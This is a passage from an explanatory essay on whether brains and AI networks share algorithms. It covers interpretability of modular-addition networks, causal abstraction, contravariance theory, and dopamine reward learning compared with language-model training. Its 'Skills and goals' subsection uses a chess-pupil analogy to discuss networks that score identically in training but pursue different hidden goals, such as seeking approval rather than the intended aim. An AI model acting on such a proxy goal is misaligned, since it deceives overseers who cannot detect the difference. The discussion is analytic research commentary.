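The same-algorithm premise is that systems that solve the same problem use the same algorithm. A fair test needs systems that certainly solve the same problem and are simple enough for researchers to work out how. A brain and a chatbot may not solve the same problem, and both are too complex. Small networks trained on one kind of sum meet both conditions, and researchers have spent several years analyzing how they work.

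Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts five hours ends at 3, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do such sums modulo 59, which gives 3,481 possible pairs of numbers. Each network scores the 59 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. All the networks they compared got every sum right on pairs held back from training.

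Neel Nanda and colleagues had already worked out how a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind large language models, did sums of this kind. They also found that training went through three phases, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) lists as memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. Early on, such a network stores the sums it has seen and fails on new ones. Much later, it acquires a method that works on both. The same network can therefore get its training sums right in two ways at different times, and the change is visible only when it is tested on sums outside the training set.

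### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues called Nanda's method the Clock and described another, the Pizza. Both begin by giving each number a point on a circle. With modulus 12, and measuring anticlockwise from the right, 10 sits at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 5 sits at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5).

The Clock adds the angles. The total is 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is the place of the number 3. The network has only the coordinates to work with, so it relies on two rules from trigonometry:

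cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 10 and 5, these give −0.43 + 0.43 = 0 and 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and (0, 1) is the position of 3. Each candidate answer's score is the cosine of its angular distance from that point, so 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, directly opposite, scores −1. The method depends on multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other.

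The Pizza averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 5 is (−0.18, −0.18), inside the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, is (0.68, 0.68). Both lie on one straight line through the centre, and so does the midpoint of almost any other pair that adds up to 3. The network therefore has to find out which line a midpoint is closest to, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. Zhong and colleagues give a recipe that uses only addition, subtraction and absolute values, apart from fixed scaling. For a midpoint (x, y), it computes

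|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2.

For 10 and 5 the results are 0 and 0.26. The point (0, 0.26) lies in the same direction as the Clock's answer but only about a quarter as far from the centre, so 3 still wins, with a score of 0.26 against 0.22 for its neighbours. (The recipe is approximate for some other sums, and trained networks use a more complicated version of it.)

The Pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but near-opposites still give a weak signal. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

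Zhong and colleagues told the methods apart by measuring how small shifts in the points for the two numbers affected the scores. The Pizza uses only the average of the points, so a shift in either should have the same effect on a score, whereas in the Clock the effects generally differ. This symmetry measured 99% in a transformer whose attention they had fixed at a constant and 33% in an ordinary one. When they cut the first network down to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75%. The reduced network's accuracy fell to 33%, and it got every sum wrong when the two numbers were certain distances apart. The accuracy of the ordinary transformer did not depend on that distance. Removing circles is one way to push an algorithm to its limits, and Marr had remarked that different algorithms then fail in different ways.

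The design of the network largely determined which method it learned. Attention, the part of a transformer that sets how heavily it weighs each piece of its input, can carry out multiplication. ReLU units perform most of the remaining computation. They pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, and two of them together can compute an absolute value. As Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention from none to full, networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Critics of the reply object that brains and networks are built from different parts, and here changing the parts changed the algorithm even though the problem and the training data stayed the same.

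Many of the networks seem to have used yet another method. By a strict test, only about a third of the one-layer networks that mastered the sums arranged the numbers in circles. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis.

### One algorithm or several

If these methods count as different algorithms, the same-algorithm premise is false even for a very simple problem. But in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

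McCracken and colleagues compare the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. The theorem does not apply directly to a prime modulus such as 59, which can't be split into smaller factors. They found that networks do something similar but approximate, with circles in place of remainders.

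The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed, for example, had three main circles. The neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52 on one circle, 20 and 39 on another, and 4 and 55 on the third. If the right answer is 0, a single circle hardly separates it from its neighbours there, which score 99.4% as much. But 7 is close to 0 on only one circle. Under the Clock's scoring rule, 7 scores 0.99 on that circle and −0.62 and 0.19 on the other two, for a total of 0.56, while 0 scores the full 3. This description holds whether the network locates the answer on each circle by multiplying coordinates or by averaging points.

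The abstract description can also be used to make predictions. McCracken and colleagues proved a theorem about how many circles a network needs if their orderings are random. Modulo 59, five circles are enough to give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough. In trained networks of several designs, including those that Zhong and colleagues had classed as Clocks and Pizzas, the number of circles did grow logarithmically with the modulus.

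Some of the same researchers later questioned whether the Clock networks had ever used the Clock. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two of the networks that Zhong's group had published, one of each kind. They looked at the layer just after attention, where the two methods should produce different results. In both networks, the points for all the pairs formed the same flat disc, as averaging would produce. In hundreds of networks they trained themselves, the two designs were almost indistinguishable on their measures. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

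This is good evidence about that layer, but networks that share an early layer can still differ further on, and Zhong and colleagues had measured differences in the networks' outputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their points together first. It formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps separate coordinates for the two numbers. A disc keeps only the sum of their two points, which still reflects how far apart the numbers are but not which came first. Because adding the torus's coordinates produces the disc, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the two shapes as members of one family. They take the result to favour universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data arrive at similar solutions. But the networks with discs respond weakly to numbers that are far apart, while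 the network with the torus responds about equally to all pairs. Whether these count as one solution or two depends on whether that difference matters for the purpose at hand.

| Description of the network | Do the Clock and the Pizza share it? | What one can predict from it |
|---|---|---|
| It returns the remainder of a + b | Yes | The answer to every sum |
| It scores the answers on several circles and adds up the scores | Yes | Roughly how many circles a given modulus needs |
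| It multiplies coordinates, or it averages points and takes absolute values | No | Which sums go wrong when only one circle is left |

So "same algorithm" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how abstract the description should be. A sufficiently abstract description makes the same-algorithm premise easy to satisfy, but the premise then supports fewer predictions, as with the loose description of hunger in people and octopuses. McCracken and colleagues place the shared solution at Marr's computational level. On that reading, their result shows only that the networks share a problem, which doesn't support the premise. But the solution includes representations and steps, so one could also place it at the algorithmic level.

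These networks are also similar to each other, because similar software trained them on the same sums. A brain differs from any of them far more than they differ from each other. Finding different methods among the networks is therefore fairly strong evidence that a brain and a network would use different methods, while finding the same method in all of them is only weak evidence that a brain would use it too.

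### What it takes to implement an algorithm

People who agree on a description still need a way to tell whether a network follows it. The Clock, the Pizza and a memorised table of every sum all produce correct answers, so correct answers can't show which one a network uses. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a stricter test, called causal abstraction, from earlier work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. Under this test, a network implements an algorithm if its internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change inside the network.

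Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used a task with four items that illustrates the test. The network must say whether the left pair and the right pair are alike, in the sense that both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm has three steps:

1. Check whether the left pair matches.
2. Check whether the right pair matches.
3. Answer yes if the two results agree, and no otherwise.

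Given cup, cup, fork, spoon, the algorithm finds a match on the left and none on the right, so it answers no. If someone replaces the result of step 1 with the result from another input, whose left pair is plate and bowl, the algorithm has no match on either side, so it answers yes. To do the same to a network, a researcher runs it on the other input, copies the activity that supposedly stores the result of step 1, and inserts it while the network is processing the first input. If the network now answers yes, it has done what the algorithm predicts. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and report how often the prediction is right.

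This is much better evidence than a match in overall performance, because a different algorithm can give the same answers to ordinary inputs while checking only the left pair as a separate step and doing everything else at once. That algorithm has no separate result for the right pair to swap.

The difficulty is deciding which activity stores the result of step 1. Networks often spread a piece of information over many units, so requiring a single unit to store the result is too strict. Most researchers use linear mappings, which combine units by weighted sums. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the mapping to be linear, and some information in networks seems to have a more complicated form.

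Sutter and colleagues proved that without some such limit the test is empty. For any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it too, there is a mapping under which the network passes, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- No layer of the network loses information about which input it received.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity would lead to each possible output.
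- The network is large enough, and ordered in the right way, to have room for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on allowing any mapping. Every layer still contains enough information to identify the input, so a complicated mapping can in effect look up the input and assign whatever value the algorithm's variable would have. After a swap, it can set the activity to a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm requires, so the mapping performs the computation that the network was supposed to perform.

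In practice, Sutter and colleagues found such mappings even for networks that could not do the task. With complicated mappings, untrained networks with random weights passed more than 80% of the tests on the four-item task. They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is Juana. The algorithm they tried to map onto these models records the order of the names and uses it to pick the answer. Models with random weights passed every test of this mapping. The algorithm could also be mapped onto the two smallest models after full training, though they never learned to complete such sentences.

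Insisting on simple mappings and testing them on new cases seems a reasonable remedy, given two observations from the same experiments. The success of linear mappings followed the largest model's actual progress on the task much more closely than that of complicated ones. And the mapping did badly on test sentences with names it had not been trained on, so it had apparently memorised details about particular names. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should matter, but they know of no principled way to decide how simple a mapping has to be. If the limit is too strict, researchers may miss an algorithm the network really uses, and if it is too loose, they will find algorithms everywhere.

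Putnam faced a similar problem when he admitted that everything satisfies some machine table. For the computational-level reply, the problem means that a claim such as "this model and the human brain share an algorithm for caring about others" has very little content until its defenders name the algorithm, limit the mapping in advance, and check predictions about interventions on both the model and the brain. Researchers can perform thousands of swaps in a network but very few in a living human brain.

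### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

Modular addition is arguably too easy to be a fair test. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that when a brain and a network share a challenging goal, the goal tightly limits the mechanisms that either could have. They call this the contravariance principle, because the number of solutions falls as the difficulty rises. Rosa Cao's later doubts about multiple realizability, described above, also rest on the idea that a demanding job limits what can do it.

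Cao and Yamins describe a landscape in which each point is a possible setting of a network's weights and the height is how well that setting performs. If the landscape has one peak, all good solutions must be similar. If it has many scattered peaks, the solution that evolution or training found is mostly an accident of history. A network's design determines its landscape, so the argument works best for two systems of similar design.

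Their best evidence comes from vision. Researchers trained networks to sort photographs into a thousand categories and compared the networks' inner layers with recordings from the visual cortex of primates. The networks were not fitted to brain data in training, but activity in their layers predicted the recordings at least as well as models that were. The networks also predicted the recordings better than idealised models that were given each object's correct category, so the resemblance did not come just from having the right answer. Having to work out the answer from an image seems to have mattered too.

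Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn part of this argument into mathematics. They compare two networks, A and B, layer by layer, and define two kinds of similarity:

- Weak alignment at a layer means that one fixed linear formula, which may also add constants, converts A's activity into B's for every input in the task, without losing information. Individual units need not correspond.
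- Strong alignment means that the units themselves correspond, each unit in A to one in B, up to a change of scale.

They also need to define when a network uses a unit for the task. A ReLU network uses a unit if some of the task's inputs drive the unit above zero and others drive it below, and the next layer uses the unit's output.

Theorem 1 assumes that A and B are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, ℓ and ℓ + 1, and that the units the task uses at layer ℓ satisfy the technical version of that definition. Then every used unit in A at layer ℓ matches a different unit in B. If A also performs the task with an error of at most ε, it follows that

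AxisAlign(A, B) ≥ m(ε) / d.

AxisAlign(A, B) is the share of A's units at layer ℓ that match a unit in B. A has d units at that layer. The error ε is how far performance may fall short, so a smaller ε is a stricter standard. The quantity m(ε) is the fewest units that any network of the same general design can use at that layer and still meet the standard. It measures how hard the task is for that layer.

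For example, suppose a layer has 1,000 units, and a network of that design must use at least 600 of them to do the task well enough. The theorem then guarantees that at least 60% of A's units match units in B. If the network needs only 20, the theorem guarantees a match for only 2%. The actual agreement could be higher in either case.

This works because a ReLU unit has a kink at zero, where its output stops being flat and starts to rise. Linear formulas can stretch and mix activity, but they can't remove a kink or shift it. If the two networks correspond linearly both before and after the kinks, the kinks must be in corresponding places, and so must the units.

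Theorem 1 assumes much of the similarity that the reply needs to establish. It can be applied to the units of a brain and a network only after someone shows that the two are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers. Real systems are never exactly aligned, but a second theorem allows for small mismatches, with a weaker guarantee as the mismatch grows. Yamins and Nayebi then prove what they call zippering theorems, which assume weak alignment only at the final layer and work backwards to derive alignment at the earlier ones.

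The zippering theorems apply only to minimal networks, roughly those with no redundant units in any layer. They also allow exceptions, but a network with randomly chosen weights has zero probability of being one. This does not rule out exceptions among trained networks, whose weights are not randomly chosen. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptions, but they leave open both that question and whether brains and artificial networks are minimal.

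The modular-addition networks are probably far from minimal, so their variety does not contradict the theorems. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used 1,024 units in a layer for a problem that needs only a few circles. Yamins and Nayebi expect m(ε)/d to be moderate or high in many large networks, because photographs and language make heavy demands on each layer and because larger models keep improving. Nobody has measured this ratio directly. They suggest measuring it by removing units or narrowing layers until performance drops. They also cite experiments by Ann Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made the activity of trained networks more similar but their weights more different.

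So the contravariance principle supports a restricted version of the same-algorithm premise. Systems of reasonably similar design that solve the same hard problem, without much spare capacity, probably have similar internal representations. That is plausible for vision, where linear comparisons between brains and networks have done well, but there is much less evidence for motivation. The closest result that Yamins and Nayebi cite concerns virtual zebrafish, in which a model of exploration predicted both the behaviour of real fish and activity across their brains. The urge to explore is only one motive, and in a fish it is very different from a person's loyalty to a friend.

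### Skills and goals

A hard task may also determine the skills a system needs without determining the goals they serve. For example, two chess pupils might win every game they play in front of their teacher, one because she wants to win and the other because he wants to please the teacher, who has so far always been pleased by a win. Both need to recognise threats, plan ahead and judge positions, and if chess is hard enough, they may do these things in much the same way. Someone examining how they represent the board might find no difference. But if the teacher one day hopes for a draw, the second pupil will try for one while the first still tries to win.

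A defender of the reply could rightly answer that if two networks match at every layer and give the same outputs, their goals cannot differ in the situations the task covers. But motivation also has to explain behaviour in new situations. Theorem 1 guarantees a match only on the task's inputs, and only for the units that the task uses. A ReLU unit that stays below zero throughout training counts as unused, however strongly it would respond to something new. The theorem therefore leaves out a unit that would switch on only when the teacher hopes for a draw. In the numerical example above, up to 400 of the 1,000 units could be without a match.

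Even matched units may play different roles in the two systems' motivation. For ReLU networks, the definition allows matched units to differ in scale by any nonzero factor, including a negative one. A unit whose activity rises with expected reward in one network could therefore match a unit in the other whose activity falls as expected reward rises. Both units represent the reward, but whether a system seeks or avoids it depends on how later layers use the signal.

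Making the task harder does not necessarily reveal the pupils' goals. Stronger opponents would force both pupils to get better at chess, and perhaps make them more alike in how they see the board. But as long as winning pleased the teacher, an observer could not tell from the games which pupil wanted what. The same problem arises with networks that have identical training scores but different goals, discussed below.

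Training could sometimes expose the difference. If the teacher preferred a draw in some games and showed it, a pupil who always played to win would do badly at pleasing the teacher. Any network that did well would have to track what the teacher wanted, and the units that did so would count as used, so contravariance might apply to them as well. But this would show only that both networks represent the teacher's wishes. A pupil who cares about the teacher and one who follows those wishes to get a good report would both need that representation. To distinguish them, the training would have to include cases where caring about the teacher and getting a good report lead to different moves.

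## Dopamine and the reward-learning algorithm shared with machines

The reply needs an algorithm that brains and machines share. The strongest known case is temporal-difference learning, a way of learning from reward that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s. Engineers use it to train programs, and many neuroscientists believe that the brain does something very similar with dopamine, which certain cells deep in the brain release. This evidence is about how brains and networks learn, and it doesn't establish what they want after training.

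### The temporal-difference error

It is often hard to tell which of many actions led to a good or bad result. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) gives the example of a rat in a maze, which may take a wrong turn many steps before it reaches the dead end. Temporal-difference learning deals with this by estimating at every step how much reward is still to come, and using each new estimate to correct the one before it.

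The estimate for a state is its value, V. When the learner moves from one state to the next, it computes an error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

Here r is the reward that arrives during the move. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ makes delayed rewards count less. A positive error means things turned out better than expected. The learner then adds a fraction of the error, set by the learning rate, to V(state).

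Suppose a light comes on and, after a pause, a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. Let γ be 1, the learning rate one half, and every starting value zero. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so we can keep the value of the moment before it at zero.

On the first trial, the error is 0 until the juice arrives, when it is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. This raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, the move from the light to the pause gives an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the value of the light to 0.25. The juice now gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the value of the pause to 0.75. On the third trial, the light produces an error for the first time, because it takes the learner from a state worth 0 to one worth 0.25.

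| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

By the tenth trial, almost all of the error has moved from the juice to the light. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1, or −1.

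The same arithmetic explains blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then plays a sound along with the light before the food arrives, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from.

### Recordings from monkeys

Schultz recorded single dopamine cells in monkeys that were learning to touch a lever when a small light came on, for a reward of juice. Before training, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells' firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice usually came, more than a second after the light. In later experiments, the juice came half a second early or late, and the cells again fired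 a burst after it.

Schultz and colleagues pointed out that the prediction error δ behaves this way. In their simulation, two cues came before a reward, and the error moved to the earlier cue over repeated trials.

Other experiments suggest that dopamine helps cause learning. Rats will press a bar to stimulate their dopamine cells electrically, and drugs that block dopamine's effects slow down learning to press a bar for food. The neuroscientist Weixing Pan found that stimulating dopamine cells at the time of a reward can be enough to make animals seek the reward, but stimulating them in place of a cue does not trigger the seeking. This fits the idea that dopamine acts as a teaching signal better than the idea that it directly makes an animal want something.

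The inventors of temporal-difference learning took their inspiration from data on how animals learn. The match is therefore less surprising, and weaker support for the same-algorithm premise, than it would be if engineers had arrived at the algorithm without looking at animals. The model also needs some way to represent how long ago the light came on. Schultz and colleagues gave each delay its own adjustable weight, but admitted that virtually nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of this time.

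### Many predictions instead of one

A later development is less open to that complaint, because the idea went from machines to brains. Ordinary temporal-difference learning estimates the average reward. AI researchers found that programs often learn better if they estimate the whole range of possible rewards, an approach called distributional reinforcement learning. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) reports that this approach can improve performance by a factor of two or more, and then looks for evidence of it in mice.

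In their model there are many value estimates for the same state, each with its own error and two learning rates:

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁺δᵢ if δᵢ is positive, and Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁻δᵢ otherwise.

If a reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, an estimate with equal learning rates for positive and negative errors settles around 0.5, the average. If the learning rate for positive errors is three times as high, the estimate settles around 0.75, because there the upward corrections (3 × 0.25) balance the downward ones (1 × 0.75). With the rates reversed, it settles around 0.25. The same drop of juice can therefore exceed a pessimistic estimate and fall short of an optimistic one.

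Dabney and colleagues tested this on existing recordings from six mice that had received one of seven amounts of liquid, chosen at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. If all dopamine cells signalled the same error, they should all have switched from a reduced to an increased response at about the same amount. Among 40 cells, some switched between the two smallest amounts and others between the two largest. A 5-microlitre drop significantly raised the activity of 13 cells and lowered that of 10. In a single mouse, it raised the activity of 6 of 16 cells and lowered that of 5. The cells' switching points were also stable, with a correlation of 0.58 between one half of the data and the other.

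Five other mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Of 31 cells, 10 were significantly optimistic, meaning they responded to the 50% odour more as they did to the 90% odour, and 9 were significantly pessimistic, responding more as they did to the 10% odour. Chance alone would produce about 3 such cells in total. As the model also implies, cells that responded more steeply to positive errors switched at larger amounts. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar variety in single cells of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the primate brain.

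This is better evidence than the original match because an algorithm designed to improve AI programs predicted the pattern of variation among dopamine cells. Earlier researchers had noticed the variation but treated it as incidental or as measurement error. Dabney and colleagues left open how it affects what an animal learns to do.

### Working backward from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that dopamine matches the reward-learning algorithm only in the experiments people had usually run. They propose that when something important happens, such as a reward, an animal looks back in memory for what came before, rather than predicting forward from each cue.

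Their model learns how often a cue has preceded the reward, and converts this into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

For example, suppose an animal hears a tone 18 times in an hour and gets 10 rewards, 9 of them after the tone. Looking back, the animal can learn that the tone preceded 90% of the rewards. Multiplying by 10/18, the ratio of rewards to tones, gives 50%, which is how often a reward followed the tone. On this account, dopamine signals whether an event's cause is worth learning. In many standard experiments, that signal looks like a prediction error.

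Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the two accounts should disagree. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region where dopamine was widely believed to signal prediction errors. In one test, mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar water at random, on average every 12 seconds. Under the prediction-error account, the first drops should cause the largest response because nothing predicts them, and the response should shrink slightly as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the response grew in every mouse and then levelled off. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so the response did not grow just because they were slow to discover that sugar is good.

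In another test, the researchers lengthened the delay between a tone and the sugar from three seconds to nine. If a reward loses a tenth of its value with every second of delay, the tone's value should fall from 0.73 to 0.39. The mice learned the new timing quickly, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly.

Some of the same researchers reported a further problem for temporal-difference learning in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). They taught two groups of 19 mice that a tone came before sugar water. One group waited about a minute between trials and the other about ten minutes. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn the connection and the second needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time. A model with a fixed learning rate per trial would predict roughly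 ten times as much training time for the second group. The pattern held for intervals from 30 seconds to 10 minutes, but not for an hour, where the mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the 1.3 this pattern predicts.

Burke and colleagues controlled for several other explanations. One was that the ten-minute group had six trials a day, against 50 for the one-minute group. But mice given six trials a day at one-minute intervals still learned slowly, so having fewer trials and rewards per day does not account for the difference. When the researchers rewarded only half the tones, doubling the time between rewards, the mice needed about half as many rewards to learn. The backward-looking model predicts this because it updates only when a reward arrives, and each update covers all the time since the previous one.

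The drop in dopamine when a reward fails to come also appeared later than the algorithm predicts. In the worked example, withholding the juice on the second trial would give an error of −0.5, before the light has produced any error. In the half-rewarded mice, the dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the drop appeared only after about 107.

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that supports prediction errors. Mice learned that a cue was followed by a reward, and then received extra rewards as well. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the original cue, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different cue signaled the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. The original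 cue came before a smaller share of all the rewards in both conditions, so a purely backward-looking learner should have lost some of the association in both. Qian and colleagues conclude that the causal account is wrong about this case. A conference poster from the same group, *Temporal difference learning models explain behavior and dopamine during contingency degradation* (Burrell, Murthy and colleagues, 2025), argues that the older theory can explain these results. In a temporal-difference model that includes the time between trials, rewards without warning make that time more valuable, so the cue raises expected value by less.

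*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as partly the same cue. If so, every cued reward still follows a familiar kind of cue, which would protect the original association. A rat experiment in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* also favoured the causal account. When researchers also gave one of two foods without a cue, the rats became less drawn to the cue for that food, but not to the cue for the other. A standard reinforcement-learning model did not easily explain the dopamine responses.

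The dispute is not settled, because the results on spacing are hard to reconcile with the usual temporal-difference models but may require only a different rule for setting the learning rate, not abandoning prediction errors. Burke and colleagues tried a version that adjusted the rate to the interval. It fitted the behaviour approximately, but they object that nothing in the theory explains the adjustment. If the causal account is right, the best-known shared algorithm will be another case in which two procedures give the same results on ordinary inputs but different results on unusual ones, as the methods for modular addition did.

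### Errors about things that are not rewards

In the formula for δ, both r and V are amounts of reward. If a rat hears a tone and then sees a light, and neither has ever come with anything good or bad, every term is zero, so there should be no error, however surprising the light is.

*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. In the three experiments reported in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers used light to activate dopamine cells while rats learned which events followed which. On the standard theory, this artificial error signal should have made the earlier cues valuable in themselves. Instead, the rats learned to connect those cues with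 what came next, whether or not it was a reward.

These results suggest that dopamine helps an animal learn which events lead to which outcomes, as well as how valuable they are. An animal that has learned these connections can work out a cue's value from the value it now places on the outcome. What the animal wants may therefore depend on more than a record of past rewards.

### How far the match extends to language models

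The first and longest stage of a language model's training is next-token prediction, where a token is a word or piece of a word. For each position in a text, the model gives every possible token a probability, and training makes the token that came next more likely. If "mat" came next and the model had given it a probability of 0.2, the error for "mat" is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The error for every other token is minus the probability the model gave it.

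Training a language model to predict the next token also corrects a prediction by comparing it with what happened, but it is not temporal-difference learning. The error has no reward term, because one token is better than another only if it is the one in the text. The text supplies the correct answer, whereas a temporal-difference learner corrects one of its own estimates with another. Every possible token also has its own error, and the model's guesses don't affect what comes next in the training text. The dopamine results closest to this kind of learning are those on neutral cues, which fit the reward formula worst.

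Reward enters at a later stage, when the model writes whole answers and something scores them, such as a program that checks a sum or a second network trained to imitate human ratings. Proximal policy optimization, the method OpenAI used for the first version of ChatGPT, usually adds another network, the critic, which estimates from a half-written answer how high the final score will be. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.3, and it rises to 0.7 after the model writes a useful step. With γ at 1, the formula from the juice example gives an error of 0 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the step earns credit before the answer is scored.

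Other methods have no critic. In group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the method compares each answer's score with the group's average. If one answer out of four is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the average is 0.25, so the right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong answer is 0.25 below. The original method also divides these differences by the spread of the scores. Every token in the right answer gets the same credit, including any false start that the model later corrected. The method does not learn to estimate the value of a half-written answer, so it has no prediction error that could move from the reward to an earlier sign of the reward.

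| Kind of learning | What the learner corrects for | Learned estimate of future reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine, on the prediction-error account | Reward better or worse than expected, moment by moment | Yes |
| Next-token prediction | The difference between the predicted and the actual token | No |
| Reinforcement learning with a critic | Score better or worse than expected, token by token | Yes, in the critic |
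| Group comparison | Score above or below the average of several answers | No |

The group method still resembles the monkeys' learning in one way. If all four answers are right, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing, much as a monkey learns nothing from juice it fully expected. Whether this makes the two algorithms the same depends on how abstractly they are described. "Reward minus expected reward" covers both, but it doesn't imply that an early cue will come to trigger the learning signal in place of the reward, or that a useful step will get credit on its own. AI companies publish few details of how they train their newest models, so outsiders often can't tell which description applies.

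Another difference is that animals keep learning throughout their lives. An essay in the magazine Asterisk notes that the stored knowledge of current AI systems stops changing once training ends.

### The same rule with different rewards

When a machine uses a learned value estimate, dopamine research supports some predictions about how that estimate changes. A fully predicted reward should change it little, a reliable early sign of reward should take on the reward's value, and a redundant sign should gain no value. For instance, if raters always prefer answers that cite a source, a critic should learn to predict a high score as soon as a citation begins.

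None of this depends on what the reward is. Replacing the juice in the worked example with a point in a game or a rater's approval would leave every number in the table the same. Schultz and colleagues noted that in engineered systems the "design goals" determine what plays the part of reward and punishment. In animals, evolution largely determined what plays those parts, and the formula does not describe what those things are.

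The result also seems more complicated than a single number. In monkeys, dopamine cells responded similarly to apple and juice, and *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes them as sending one global reward signal to large parts of the brain. This signal does not indicate which reward came. Schultz and colleagues warned in 1997 that an animal relying on this signal alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

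Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, according to Asterisk. They respond to different combinations of the fly's internal states and, to some extent, to events outside it. Each kind signals to its own part of the mushroom body, where flies learn associations. The dopamine cells in Dabney's mice differed in another way, encoding optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the same reward. If each of the fly's signals trains a different association, the fly's learning can't be described with a single reward r.

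Some animals generate their own rewards. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine cells respond when a note comes out closer to or further from the remembered song than usual. When the bird sings to a possible mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and it performs the song as learned. A researcher who knew only the temporal-difference rule could not have predicted that matching a remembered song would count as a reward, or that it would stop counting in front of a possible mate.

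People and language models also differ in what rewards them. A child may find a parent's smile rewarding from birth, through the inborn part of the brain that some researchers call its steering system. A language model gets its reward from a rating or a correct answer, and has no equivalent of the smile unless somebody builds one. What an animal finds rewarding can also change with the state of its body, without any new learning, as the salt-deprived rats discussed next show. Finding the same update rule in a person and a machine is therefore a reason to expect the same rewards to produce the same changes in value, but not a reason to expect both to have the same rewards.

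## Salt-deprived rats and Parkinson's patients

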